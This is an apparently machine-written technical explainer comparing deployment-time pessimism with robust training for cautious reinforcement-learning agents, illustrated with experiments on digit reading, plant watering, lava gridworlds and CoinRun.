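# Pessimism Added at Deployment versus Robustness Built In During Training

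## Two ways to make a learned agent cautious

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do from the results of its own actions. Its designers supply a reward, a number that scores each step, and training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time. The result is a policy, the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. Many agents also learn value estimates, or Q-values, which predict the total future reward after a given action in a given state.

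*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns to drive from experience. Suppose the car gets a point for every stretch of road it covers and a heavy penalty for a crash. After a summer of practice, it has good estimates of the value of keeping its speed and of slowing down on a dry road, and its policy picks the action with the higher estimate. When it snows, the tyres grip less and the road looks different, so the danger rises just when the car has the least experience to base its estimates on. A human driver slows down, but ordinary learning algorithms do not produce that habit by themselves. A network that has never been given a picture of snow still outputs a value for every action, with no indication that the value is a guess.

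Snow is an example of a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Engineers who anticipate snow can include it in the simulator or write a rule for white roads. Shifts that the designers did not anticipate are harder to handle, because they are not represented in the training data, the perturbations the agent was trained against, or the safety rules. Good performance in familiar conditions is a poor guide to performance under such a shift. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three imaginary agents whose conditions steadily worsen. All three average a return of 10, but the one that starts highest finishes lowest.

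The engineers can make the car more cautious in broadly two ways. Deployment-time pessimism leaves the car's networks unchanged but changes how it uses their value estimates on the road. When an estimate is uncertain, the car acts as if the bad end of its range were true. Robust training exposes the car to ice, worn brakes and crosswinds during training until its ordinary policy can handle them. It is called adversarial training when an opponent or an attack algorithm searches for the hard conditions.

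### The two objectives

Acting pessimistically requires some measure of how far to trust a value estimate. A common one comes from an ensemble, which is several networks trained separately on the same task. Training brings their estimates together where experience is plentiful, but the estimates tend to vary where there is too little experience to constrain them. Their disagreement therefore serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Mohammedalamen and colleagues use a die to distinguish this from chance. Nobody knows which number a roll will produce, and study does not remove that uncertainty. A person may also not know whether the die is fair, but that ignorance shrinks with every roll. The car's trouble with snow comes mostly from this second kind of uncertainty.

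Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the value that member i of the ensemble gives to action a in state s. The pessimistic agent picks the action with the highest lower bound, a deliberately low value estimate. Two versions are in use:

lower bound(s, a) = the minimum over i of Qᵢ(s, a)

lower bound(s, a) = the mean of the Qᵢ(s, a) − k × their spread

The spread is the standard deviation, and k sets the degree of caution.

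Robust training starts from an uncertainty set U, the collection of models, rewards or perturbations over which the method takes the worst case. In the standard version, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out, each member P of the set is a complete account of how the environment responds to actions. U might hold every account whose probabilities lie within some small distance of those estimated from data. Let R(π, P) be the expected total reward of policy π in environment P, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor a little below 1. The aim is then:

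find the policy π that maximises the minimum, over P in U, of R(π, P)

Grand-Clément describes this as a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an adversary then chooses the environment where that policy performs worst.

The two objectives have the same form. Each maximises something under the least favourable member of a set.

| | Deployment-time pessimism | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
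| Maximises over | actions in the current state | whole policies |
| Takes the minimum over | value estimates from finished networks | environments or perturbations chosen by the designers |
| Takes it when | at every decision | during training |
| Network weights | stay fixed | change |

The version with k contains no minimum, but *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) shows that it is nearly the same as taking one. If the members' values follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum of N of them is roughly m − cσ, where c depends only on N. The paper's formula gives c as about 0.6 for two networks, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for five hundred. Adding networks therefore makes the minimum more pessimistic, even if the situation is unchanged.

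The contents of the set matter more than the shared form. An ensemble contains models whose differing predictions the training data didn't settle, while a robust-training set contains the changes that someone thought to include. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) separates these two problems, and its algorithm takes a worst case over both errors in the estimated model and differences between the environment that produced the data and the one where the agent will act. More data from driving on dry roads reduces the error in the model of dry roads but doesn't prepare the agent for snow.

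Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, study policies that must work in a new environment with no data from it. A policy is guaranteed to earn at least its worst-case return over the set only if the set includes the new environment. They prove that, in that case, the chosen policy's return falls short of the best possible return by no more than the largest amount by which the worst-case return understates any policy's true return. A designer can always secure the guarantee by making the set very large, but the guaranteed return may then be too low to be useful.

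The timing of the minimum has a less obvious effect. If an agent takes the minimum separately for each action, as the ensemble rule does, it can end up guarding against a worst case that no single model contains. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions, one leading to a place with a reward of 1 and the other to a place with no reward, after which the agent returns to the start. The uncertainty set has two models, which differ in which action is the good one. A policy without memory does best by tossing a coin each time, for an average reward of 0.5 per trip. A policy with memory tosses the coin once, sees which place it reaches, and goes to the good place on every later trip, whichever model is true. But when each action is scored by its own minimum, both score zero, because each has a model in which it earns nothing. If a third action with a certain reward of 0.3 is added, the agent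 takes it forever, although the coin toss was worth 0.5 in either model. Robust training can have the same fault, since many of its methods also let the adversary choose separately for each state and action because the computation is otherwise hard.

Robust training in the broad sense also includes domain randomisation, which trains the agent on randomly varied versions of its environment. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) points out that this optimises the average case. The objective usually doesn't include a minimum over the variations, so an agent can perform well on average and still do terribly in a rare one.

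### Three networks and two actions

Suppose the car has an ensemble of three networks. Action A is to keep its speed and action B is to slow down. On a snowy road, the members agree about B but disagree strongly about A. The last row of the table covers a different case, in which all three members overrate A.

| | Member values | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
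| Action A | 10, 9, −4 | 5 | −4 | −1.4 |
| Action B | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Action A, all wrong together | 10, 9, 8 | 9 | 8 | 8.2 |

An agent that uses the mean picks A, while one that uses the minimum, or the mean minus one standard deviation, picks B. A little caution is enough to change the choice, since the agent picks B whenever k, the number of standard deviations subtracted, is above about 0.31.

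The usual way to choose a rule between the mean and the minimum is conditional value at risk, which at level λ averages the worst fraction λ of outcomes. When the quantity is a cost, as in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), the worst outcomes are the largest ones. For the three members' values for A, a level of 1 gives the mean, 5, and a level of one third gives the minimum, −4. A level of two thirds averages −4 and 9 to get 2.5, and the agent picks B by a small margin.

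Conditional value at risk can be written as a worst case. In Grand-Clément's equivalent form, an adversary may reweight the outcomes, so long as no outcome's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/λ. With λ at two thirds, each member's weight can rise from a third to a half. The adversary puts half on −4 and half on 9, and the answer is again 2.5. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) established the link for tasks with many steps, where minimising the conditional value at risk of the cost amounts to minimising expected cost under the worst modelling errors that a fixed budget allows. The budget covers the whole journey, so an adversary that uses some of it on one icy bend has less left for the next.

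Many risk-averse methods use conditional value at risk to average over the worst chance outcomes. Mohammedalamen and colleagues note that such methods have no effect in a task whose rewards involve no chance, however strange the situation. Caution in unfamiliar situations has to come from epistemic uncertainty, which here means the disagreement between networks.

In the last row of the table, all three networks have extrapolated from dry roads and are wrong in the same direction. The minimum is 8, so the agent keeps its speed, and k would have to exceed 7 before it slowed down. Pessimism depends on uncertainty being substantially larger for actions outside the training data, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, but an ensemble may not meet that expectation. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a simple ensemble of value networks has very little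 diversity in practice, so it underestimates uncertainty and leaves the agent more prone to take unfamiliar actions.

An and colleagues found one reason an ensemble can fail to penalize unfamiliar actions. Their networks agreed on the value of actions in the data, as they should, but they could also agree on the slope, meaning how the value changes as the action moves away from the data. When the slopes line up, the agent can move away from the data in at least one direction while the networks' estimates stay close together, so the lower bound barely drops. The researchers added a training term that pushes the slopes apart, which cut the number of networks needed to as little as a tenth. This gives the ensemble more ways to disagree, but it cannot ensure that any of the networks is right about an unfamiliar condition such as snow.

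### Where pessimism enters

Pessimism can be added at three points: when a network learns values from logged data, when an agent with frozen networks selects an action, and in the training environment. The same formula can appear at more than one of these points, which makes the literature easy to misread.

Most of the confusion between the two approaches arises in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. The agent can greatly overestimate the value of an action that is rare in the log, and it cannot gather new experience to correct the error. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes the standard remedy, a lower bound of the form "estimate minus λ times uncertainty". Offline methods usually apply this bound during training, but people often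 group it with the deployment rule because the two have the same form. In *UNIQ* (2026), for example, the network learns to predict the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and the method subtracts κ times the ensemble's spread from that next value before using it in the training target.

A deployment rule subtracts its penalty once, from the finished estimate, while a penalty inside the learning target passes from each state to the states that lead to it and accumulates. If the spread were σ everywhere and the task never ended, a discount factor of 0.99 would turn a penalty of κσ per step into a total of 99κσ. A trained-in penalty can therefore steer the agent away from actions that lead to uncertain states many turns later. However, changing κ requires retraining the agent.

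Offline pessimism also has the max-min form. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) presents a version that keeps every value function consistent with the log, scores each policy by the lowest of them, and picks the policy with the best score. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) describe conservative offline methods in general as choosing the policy with the best worst-case value across models that fit the data. They say the methods differ only in their uncertainty set and degree of robustness. Conservative value learning happens during training, but its uncertainty set resembles the ensemble rule's because it contains what the log left open and no deliberate perturbations, so it is best to treat it as a separate case.

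The action selector in *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a purer example of deployment-time pessimism. The agent also learns from a log, but when it acts, it lists candidate actions and scores each by the ensemble mean minus λ times the spread, plus a bonus for resembling the logged behaviour. Both λ and the number of candidates can change without retraining. The penalty matters because a longer list is more likely to include a poor candidate with a very high estimate, which an agent that simply takes the maximum would choose. Some methods use a bound twice. For example, *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (Guo, 2026) builds uncertainty into both the value updates and the final choice of action. Only a test that varies these two steps separately can show which one made such an agent cautious.

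Herremans and colleagues apply the uncertainty set of robust training to an agent that has finished training normally. Before each action, the agent plans ahead with a learned model of its environment. At every imagined step, an adversary shifts the predicted next state, within a fixed radius, to wherever the agent's value estimate is lowest. No weights change, so this counts as deployment-time pessimism. In two simulated robot tasks, a reaching arm and a hopping leg, the method reduced the loss of performance when the experimenters altered masses, friction, damping or gearing. On the hopping leg, a larger radius helped up to about 0.075, but performance fell at 0.12. The planner also needed a second safeguard, which cut the imagined future short wherever an ensemble of models disagreed. In a test on the arm without this safeguard, the agent did worse than with no planning at all. The experiments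 compared the method with the unmodified agent and with planning without the adversary, but not with a robustly trained agent, so they do not show which approach is better.

Two other kinds of method don't fit neatly into either category. Some offline algorithms train an adversarial model of the world alongside the policy, which is robust training in a simulated environment built from logged data. Quantilizers, which sample from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted policy's actions, are cautious because they stay close to that policy rather than because they take a minimum over value estimates.

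### Judging a cautious agent

The first thing to measure in a cautious agent is its behavior after a shift, which takes two numbers. Catastrophe rate is the share of runs that end in the outcome its designers most want to avoid, such as a crash. Return is the total reward. A car that never leaves the garage has a catastrophe rate of zero but earns no reward, so neither number is enough alone. Borrowing from car crash tests, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend running the same agent in the same simulation with the same random seeds, once with the shift and once without. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the shift.

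Caution also lowers returns in familiar conditions and in conditions that turn out to be harmless. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines. The log contains plays of only one machine, which pays out half the time, and the ensemble's uncertainty about the other is about ten times as large. If the penalty on uncertainty is big enough, the agent plays the known machine forever. An agent that maximises its average return over the ensemble and remembers what has happened tries the unknown machine, then commits to the better one. It loses a little when the unknown machine is worse and gains clearly when it is better. The same kind of experiment is more dangerous in a car on an icy road, where it could cause a fatal crash.

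A result under shift is hard to interpret without knowing whether the shift lay inside the uncertainty set. If a robustly trained car practised on ice in simulation, handling ice well is evidence that the training worked. Handling sand, which was not in the simulator, is evidence of how the car copes with conditions its designers did not anticipate. The corresponding check for an ensemble is whether its members disagreed under the new conditions, since a lower bound has no effect where they agree.

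It also matters whether the agent has a fallback action that is acceptable in any situation, such as stopping or asking for help. In the worked example, B is the fallback, since all three networks value it at 3. If B's values were 3, 3 and −5 instead, both pessimistic rules would switch the car back to A. A pessimistic rule can only rank the available actions, so when none is safe, it selects the one with the least bad estimate. Designers can label a fallback by hand, but Mohammedalamen and colleagues want the agent to find the cautious action for itself. They argue that what counts as safe differs from task to task, and that labelling is hardest in the complicated tasks where safety matters most.

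## A digit reader shown pictures of clothing

The main experiment in a paper by Mohammedalamen and colleagues, first posted in 2021 and published in October 2025, uses a much simpler agent than the car. The agent is given a picture and picks one of eleven actions. In training, the pictures are handwritten digits. Ten of the actions name a digit, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for the right name and 0 for a wrong one. The eleventh action always gives a reward of 0.25. The researchers call it asking for help, though the agent is given only numbered options. Each picture is a separate task, so the value of an action is its immediate reward.

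After training, the agent gets pictures of clothing or letters. It receives no reward for its answers, and no digit is a correct label for a piece of clothing, so the researchers judge it by whether it asks for help. An ordinary agent, which trains one network and takes the action with the highest estimate, asks for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures. It asks only if all ten of its estimates for the digit names are below 0.25, and on an unfamiliar picture at least one is usually higher.

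The study tests only deployment-time pessimism. Its agents differ in how they use their trained networks, and none of them had robust training.

### Optimising against the worst networks

The researchers trained 2,000 networks to predict rewards from the 60,000 digit images. Each network started from different random weights and saw the images in a different order. To turn the ensemble into a cautious policy, they used an objective called k-of-N, from Chen and Bowling, in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*. Here k is a number of networks, not the multiplier in the lower bound described earlier. The policy starts out random, and the procedure then repeats four steps:

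1. Draw N networks from the ensemble.
2. Calculate what the current policy would earn if each network's predictions were true, and keep the k networks under which it earns least.
3. Average the predictions of those k networks, and work out how much better each action would do than the current policy. This difference is the action's regret.
4. Add any positive regret to a running total for that action, and choose actions from now on in proportion to their totals.

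The digit reader went through 100 rounds, each with new networks. With N at 20, that requires 2,000 networks, which is why the ensemble was so large. The most cautious policy was 1-of-20, followed by 1-of-10 and 5-of-10. A 10-of-10 policy keeps every network it draws, so it optimises the average and has no pessimism. As N grows, the objective approaches conditional value at risk at level k/N. The agent does a lot of computing before it acts, but the networks' weights never change.

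Step 2 ranks networks by the whole policy's performance, so k-of-N avoids the needless caution, described earlier, that comes from scoring each action by its own minimum. Suppose half the networks predict a reward of 1 for calling a boot "1", the other half predict it for "7", and all of them predict 0 for every other digit. Tossing a coin between "1" and "7" earns an average of 0.5 under every network, so a k-of-N agent does that instead of asking for help. If the networks split evenly among m digits, choosing one of those digits at random earns an average of 1/m, and asking for help is better only when m is above four.

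The level of caution therefore depends on the reward for asking for help. When the researchers raised this reward to 0.5, the cautious agents asked for help on almost all the unfamiliar pictures, and when they lowered it to 0.1, the agents asked less often. The ranking of the policies from most to least cautious stayed the same. The researchers set the reward for the safe action, although they didn't tell the agent which action was safe.

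### One picture or ten thousand

The researchers ran the procedure on new pictures in two ways. In the all-images regime, it produces one policy for the whole test set (10,000 pictures of clothing or 20,800 of letters) and ranks networks by the policy's average reward over that set. In the single-image regime, it runs from scratch for each picture.

| | Asks for help on clothing | Asks for help on letters |
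|---|---|---|
| Single network, no pessimism | under 2% | about 1% |
| 1-of-20, all images | 29% | 6% |
| 1-of-20, single image | 89% | 68% |

The two regimes give different results because they pick the worst network over different sets of pictures. Suppose one network predicts a reward of 1 for calling a boot "3" and 0 for calling a shirt "8", while a second network predicts the reverse. A policy that answers "3" and "8" averages 0.5 under either network, which is better than asking for help. If the boot is the only picture, the second network is the worst one and predicts a reward of 0 for "3", so the agent asks for help. Over 10,000 pictures, these differences largely cancel out, so the worst of twenty networks on the whole set may still predict a fairly high reward for calling any particular boot a digit.

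An agent in use would usually meet unfamiliar inputs one at a time, so the single-image figures are more relevant. The all-images policy needs the complete set of pictures before it can answer the first. Even in the single-image regime, the agent stayed confident about some letters and did not ask for help. These were mostly letters that look like digits, such as o, s, i, l and z.

This caution reduced performance on familiar digits only slightly. The single-image 1-of-20 policy classified 96.9% of test digits correctly, against 99.4% for 10-of-10, and requested help on 2.8%, against 0.02%. Wrong answers fell from about 0.6% to 0.3%, so on 10,000 digits, about 280 extra help requests prevented about 30 mistakes. Because a help request still gives a reward of 0.25, the average reward fell only from 0.994 to 0.976. In the all-images regime, performance on familiar digits fell by almost nothing,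 but the policy was also less cautious. With the help reward at 0.5, the single-image policy requested help on about 7.6% of familiar digits.

### Why the networks agree about help

Pessimism leads to the help action only if the networks make similar predictions for it on pictures they weren't trained on. Mohammedalamen and colleagues attribute this similarity to the last layer of each network, which multiplies a picture's features by weights and adds a constant called the bias. The simplest way to predict 0.25 for every digit is to set the help action's weights to zero and its bias to 0.25. Any training method that favours small weights will tend toward that solution. The features of a boot then don't affect the prediction, so all the networks predict 0.25.

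The other ten outputs depend on the picture, because they are used to distinguish digits such as 3 and 8. Their weights stay large, and unfamiliar features give them different values in different networks. The networks in the ensemble therefore give similar values for help but not for the other outputs, even though nobody labelled help as safe.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The digit networks were trained without weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, so any preference for small weights had to come from the training process itself. There is also another reason to expect constant outputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found across eight datasets that a network's output tends to drift toward one fixed answer as its inputs become less like the training data. That answer is roughly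 the best prediction possible without using the input. The signal from an unfamiliar input tends to shrink as it passes through the layers, so the biases determine the output. The paper also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network.

If the digit reader ignored the image, its best estimates would be about 0.1 for each digit name, since each digit makes up about a tenth of the images, and 0.25 for asking for help. A single network whose estimates drifted all the way to these values would ask for help every time. The actual network asked for help on under 2% of the clothing pictures, so at least one of its ten digit estimates must usually have stayed well above 0.1. The drift may help keep the help estimate steady, but it was not enough to make a single network cautious.

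The networks also need enough data to learn that help is reliable. The researchers tested this by adding random noise to the rewards, so that a single example could not settle the value of help, and training on 1%, 10% or all of the digits. With 1%, or 600 images, lowering k did not make the agent ask for help more often, because the networks had too little training for their estimates of the value of help to agree either. An ensemble with very little training can therefore be highly uncertain without being cautious. With 10%, pessimism had a stronger effect than with the full set.

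### Caution without an obvious safe action

The help action is easy to find because its reward never varies. In a second task there is no help action, and the ten digit names carry different stakes. Correctly naming digit *a* earns a reward of *a* + 1, and using that name wrongly gives a penalty of (*a* + 2)/9. Calling a picture "0" wins 1 or loses about 0.22, and calling it "9" wins 10 or loses about 1.22. If all digits are equally likely, a blind guess has an expected reward of −0.1 for every name, so the low names are safer only because less is at stake. A detector for unfamiliar pictures would help little here because it would have no designated safe action to switch to.

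On clothing, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 policies chose lower names on average than the policies without pessimism, in both regimes. On letters, the differences were smaller in the all-images regime, perhaps because many letters look like digits, but the policies ranked in the same order.

A third task restores the option to ask for help and adds a signal that shows whether help is available. When the signal is on, asking earns 0.05, which is more than any wrong name earns and less than any right one. Asking when the signal is off brings a penalty of 11/9, the same as the worst mistake. The cautious policies asked for help much more than the others when it was available, and when it wasn't, they never asked and chose the low names instead. This result is stronger than the first because no single action is always safe, so the agent has to tell whether help is available.

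The single-image 1-of-20 policy also did much worse on familiar digits. With help available, it named only 84.1% correctly and asked for help on 10.4%, while the 10-of-10 policy got 99.3% right. Without help as a fallback, the cautious policy's accuracy was 88.5%, so it misnamed more than one in ten digits that the same ensemble could read almost perfectly on average. Wrong answers are penalized more heavily when they name a high digit than a low one, so any uncertainty about a 9 gives a pessimistic policy reason to call it something else.

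### A car that has only seen obstacles in the ditch

The last task in the study involves planning ahead. A car drives up a small grid with a two-lane road and a ditch on each side. It can see two rows ahead but can move up to three rows per step, so at full speed it enters a row it hasn't seen. It earns 1 point for each space forward, loses 2 for each space in the ditch, and loses points equal to twice its speed when it hits an obstacle. Obstacles appear only in the ditches during training, but also on the road in the test.

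The researchers trained another 2,000 networks and compared policies with N at 20 and k from 1 to 20. The more pessimistic policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Policies with little or no pessimism drove at full speed almost all the time, just as they had in familiar conditions. The training data contained plenty of evidence that speed on the road was rewarded, but none about collisions there. Some networks applied the penalty from the ditch to the road as well, and others did not. The average prediction hid this disagreement, but the most pessimistic predictions included the penalty, which made slowing down worthwhile.

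The car had no help action and no information that braking was safe. But it had experienced collisions in a different place, so some networks had a penalty to carry over. The computation also used the true rules of the new world, including how the car moves and where obstacles can appear. Only the penalty for hitting an obstacle on the road was unknown.

### What the experiments leave out

Throughout the study, only rewards are uncertain, and the agent always knows how its actions change its situation. That assumption fails on snow, where braking no longer slows the car as it did on a dry road. Mohammedalamen and colleagues name this as a main limit of the method. They write that when the effects of actions are also uncertain, a sound algorithm apparently has to search through policies that depend on everything that has happened so far, which quickly becomes impractical.

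The agent also computes its policy only after it is given the new situation. This is reasonable, though slow, for a single picture. In the driving task, the agent has to solve for every state of the new grid before it sets off. This takes about three minutes because the grid is small, on top of about 833 processor-hours spent earlier on training the networks. A larger environment would need approximate versions of the method, which the study did not test.

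The comparison isolates the effect of pessimism, because the cautious (1-of-10) and incautious (10-of-10) agents draw on the same ensemble. But it includes no rival whose caution comes from training. One candidate comes from Kang and colleagues, who build caution into the rewards by giving 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best reward estimate that ignores the image is −3.5 for every class, well below the 0 for abstaining. An estimate that drifts only part of the way towards −3.5 can therefore be enough to make a single network abstain. This method needs neither an ensemble nor a worst-case calculation, but it isn't robust training in the usual sense, since the network is never trained on altered images.

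Other methods train a network to be less confident on unfamiliar data. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi et al., 2024) reports that its version beat existing methods for deciding when to abstain on four datasets with unseen kinds of data. A digit reader trained this way might match 89% on clothing with one network instead of 2,000, or it might fail on pictures unlike its practice set. The study that used 2,000 networks didn't test this, so it supports adding pessimism over adding none, but doesn't show how adding pessimism compares with training.

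### A robot that cannot always see its rewards

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, apply the method to an agent whose rewards are sometimes hidden. Their simulated robot waters plants in a room. It earns 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It sees these rewards only in the left half of the room. In the right half, it relies on a network that predicts them from what happened on the left.

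When both halves hold the same kind of plant, this works and the prediction error is almost identical on the two sides. The researchers then put cacti in the right half only. The robot never sees the penalty of 1 for watering a cactus, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants.

To test caution, they let the robot see both plants and cacti on the left and added unfamiliar plants on the right. The robot recognises each type by three on-off signals: 1-1-0 for an ordinary plant, 0-1-1 for a cactus, and other combinations for the unfamiliar plants. An ensemble of 500 networks predicted the reward. The table gives the average number of waterings per episode over 30 runs.

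| | Single network | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants, rewards visible | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary plants, rewards hidden | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Unfamiliar plant 1-0-0 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar plant 1-1-1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The robot hardly ever watered the other three unfamiliar types under any policy. The 1-0-0 plant's signals are the exact opposite of a cactus's, and the single network treated it as something like an especially good plant. Watering of this plant fell by about four fifths between the single network and 1-of-10, but roughly 85% of that drop had already happened at 10-of-10, which only averages the networks. The single-network figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02, so the benefit of averaging could be much smaller or larger.

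The change from 10-of-10, the plain average, to 1-of-10 shows the effect of pessimism. It cut watering of the 1-0-0 plant by 39%, from 1.23 to 0.75, and watering of ordinary plants by about 12% on both sides of the room. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compare the cautious policies mainly with the single network. In that comparison caution appears to have no downside, since the robot waters ordinary plants more often than it does with the single network. Compared with the plain average, caution has the modest downside that the robot waters ordinary plants less.

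This version is also less clearly a case of pessimism added at deployment, because the pessimistic rewards are used to train the network that estimates long-run value, so changing k means retraining it. The researchers did not test the cautious policies in the room where cacti appeared only on the right, the one setting where the robot's mistake was known to do harm.

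## Lava gridworlds and the CoinRun game

An earlier study tested both pessimism and more varied training, which the experiments with digits and plants did not compare. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents in different numbers of small simulated worlds containing lava. They then added safeguards to the trained agents and counted how often each version fell into lava in worlds it had not seen.

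The unseen worlds came from the same random generator as the training worlds, so the shift was mild. The agents had met lava in training, but in different places. The researchers wanted to know whether an agent could avoid a danger it had already experienced when its designers could simulate only a few of the situations where that danger might appear.

### Nine networks and a veto

The first world is a five-by-five grid with one lava cell and one goal cell. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping on the lava, and 0 if it does neither within 50 moves. Kenton and colleagues count stepping on the lava as a catastrophe and running out of moves as an acceptable failure. In the harder version, the agent sees only the three-by-three block around it and uncovers the rest of the map as it moves.

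The plain agent uses a single network to estimate a Q-value for each move, then takes the move with the highest value. After training on 1,000 grids, it still walked into lava in some grids it had not seen.

The researchers tried two main additions. One was an ensemble of nine networks, whose Q-values the agent averages before it picks a move. The other was a blocking classifier, which is a separate network. During training, the researchers stored every state and move with a label for whether the move led into lava, and they later trained the classifier to predict that label. At run time, the classifier checks the agent's highest-valued move and blocks it if the predicted chance of lava is above a threshold. It then checks the next-best move, and so on. If it blocks every move, the episode ends, so stopping is the fallback action.

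Averaging nine networks and adding a classifier to block dangerous actions both cut catastrophes significantly, even with very few training grids. In one unseen grid, one of the networks would have stepped into the lava on its own. The average of all nine avoided that step, and the classifier also blocked it.

Once the agents had trained on more than 100 grids, the agent whose classifier could veto actions reached the goal in fewer unseen grids than the plain agent did. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the classifier raised too many false alarms. They also cite earlier work on similar gridworlds, in which agents generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 grids. In a world this small, enough variety in training might make a veto unnecessary, though the earlier work did not measure safety separately.

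The ensemble result is weak evidence about pessimism, because no agent in the study chose its moves by a lower bound. An average can favour a dangerous move that the minimum would rule out, as with the three networks on the snowy road. A majority vote, which the researchers also tried, can do the same. Averaging helps when a few networks are wrong, but a lower bound can also help when most are. The digit-reading experiments did compare averaging with a lower bound.

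The classifier is not a test of pessimism either, since it is a single network with no measure of epistemic uncertainty.

### Danger several steps away

The second world was CoinRun, a video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. A program can generate as many levels as the researchers want. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava, which shortened training. They trained five agents separately for each training set size, which was 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. These agents learn a policy directly, along with an estimate of each state's value. The researchers combined each group of five by either taking a majority vote or averaging the agents' preferences.

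Both kinds of combined agent fell into lava about as often as a single agent, though slightly less often when there were only 10 training levels.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the timing of the danger explains the difference. In the grid, the agent lands in lava exactly one step after the fatal move. In CoinRun, the character jumps and lands in lava a few steps later, and it cannot change course in mid-air. A blocking classifier like the one in the grid would have the same trouble in CoinRun, because it learns to recognise the last move before the harm, and by then the outcome is already settled.

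The scoring may have contributed too. Running out of time scored better than touching lava in the grid, but in CoinRun both carried a 5-point penalty. The researchers again counted only lava as a catastrophe. Apart from any discounting of later rewards, a CoinRun agent had no reason to wait at the edge rather than attempt a bad jump.

The training was also not very varied by the game's standards. In the original version, Cobbe and colleagues gave every agent the same amount of practice and varied only the number of levels. With the better of their two main networks, agents trained on 100 levels solved 99.4% of those levels but only 66.6% of unseen ones. Success on unseen levels rose to 80.3% with 500 training levels, 95.9% with 4,000 and 98.3% with an unlimited supply. These figures measure success, not safety, and the original game has more obstacles. Still, 200 levels is far fewer than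 an agent needs to get the full benefit of variety, so the lava study can't show whether an ensemble adds anything to an agent with thoroughly varied training.

The ensemble was more useful as an alarm. Kenton and colleagues calculated a warning score for each state:

U = αμ + βσ

μ and σ are the mean and spread of the five agents' value estimates, and α and β are weights. With α at 1 and β at −k, U is the usual lower bound, but it is used to decide when to call a human, not to rank actions. The researchers ran the agents on 1,000 unseen levels and measured how many catastrophes a threshold on U would catch at a given rate of false alarms. For agents trained on 10 levels, including the spread improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less at ten steps, and less for agents trained on more levels.

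The alarm is less useful in practice because the character is already in the air one step before the lava, so a human who takes over at that point cannot save it. The warning has to come before the jump, when the spread adds less.

### Knowing when to ask

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested help requests in CoinRun. The coin is always at the far right in training but can be anywhere in the test. The agent learns to run right, which earns the same reward in training as looking for the coin. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when the agent still runs right in levels where the coin is elsewhere. When the agent asks for help, a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, chooses the action.

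Trinh and colleagues tried five signals based on the agent's own action probabilities, such as how strongly it preferred its top action. Each was better than never asking for help, but the agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the wall at the right, and rarely when it met the coin. Asking at random, equally often, worked clearly better than these signals and about as well as a detector trained to spot unusual observations. The researchers think random requests do well because many come early in the level, before the agent has made its mistake.

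They trained a decision rule on the test levels to see how much better the timing could be. With the raw picture as input, the rule had the agent ask on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With only the agent's internal features as input, the figures were 6.1% with the coin present and 13.4% without. The agent apparently had no internal representation of the coin, so a signal based on its internal features could not flag the coin as out of place. The experiment did not include an ensemble, but an ensemble would also give no warning if all its networks ignored the coin.

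*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 19 environments, including harder CoinRun levels, and compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert the agent had never worked with. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random was again among the strongest. In 10 of the 19 environments, a rule trained on the test conditions did substantially better than the best practical method.

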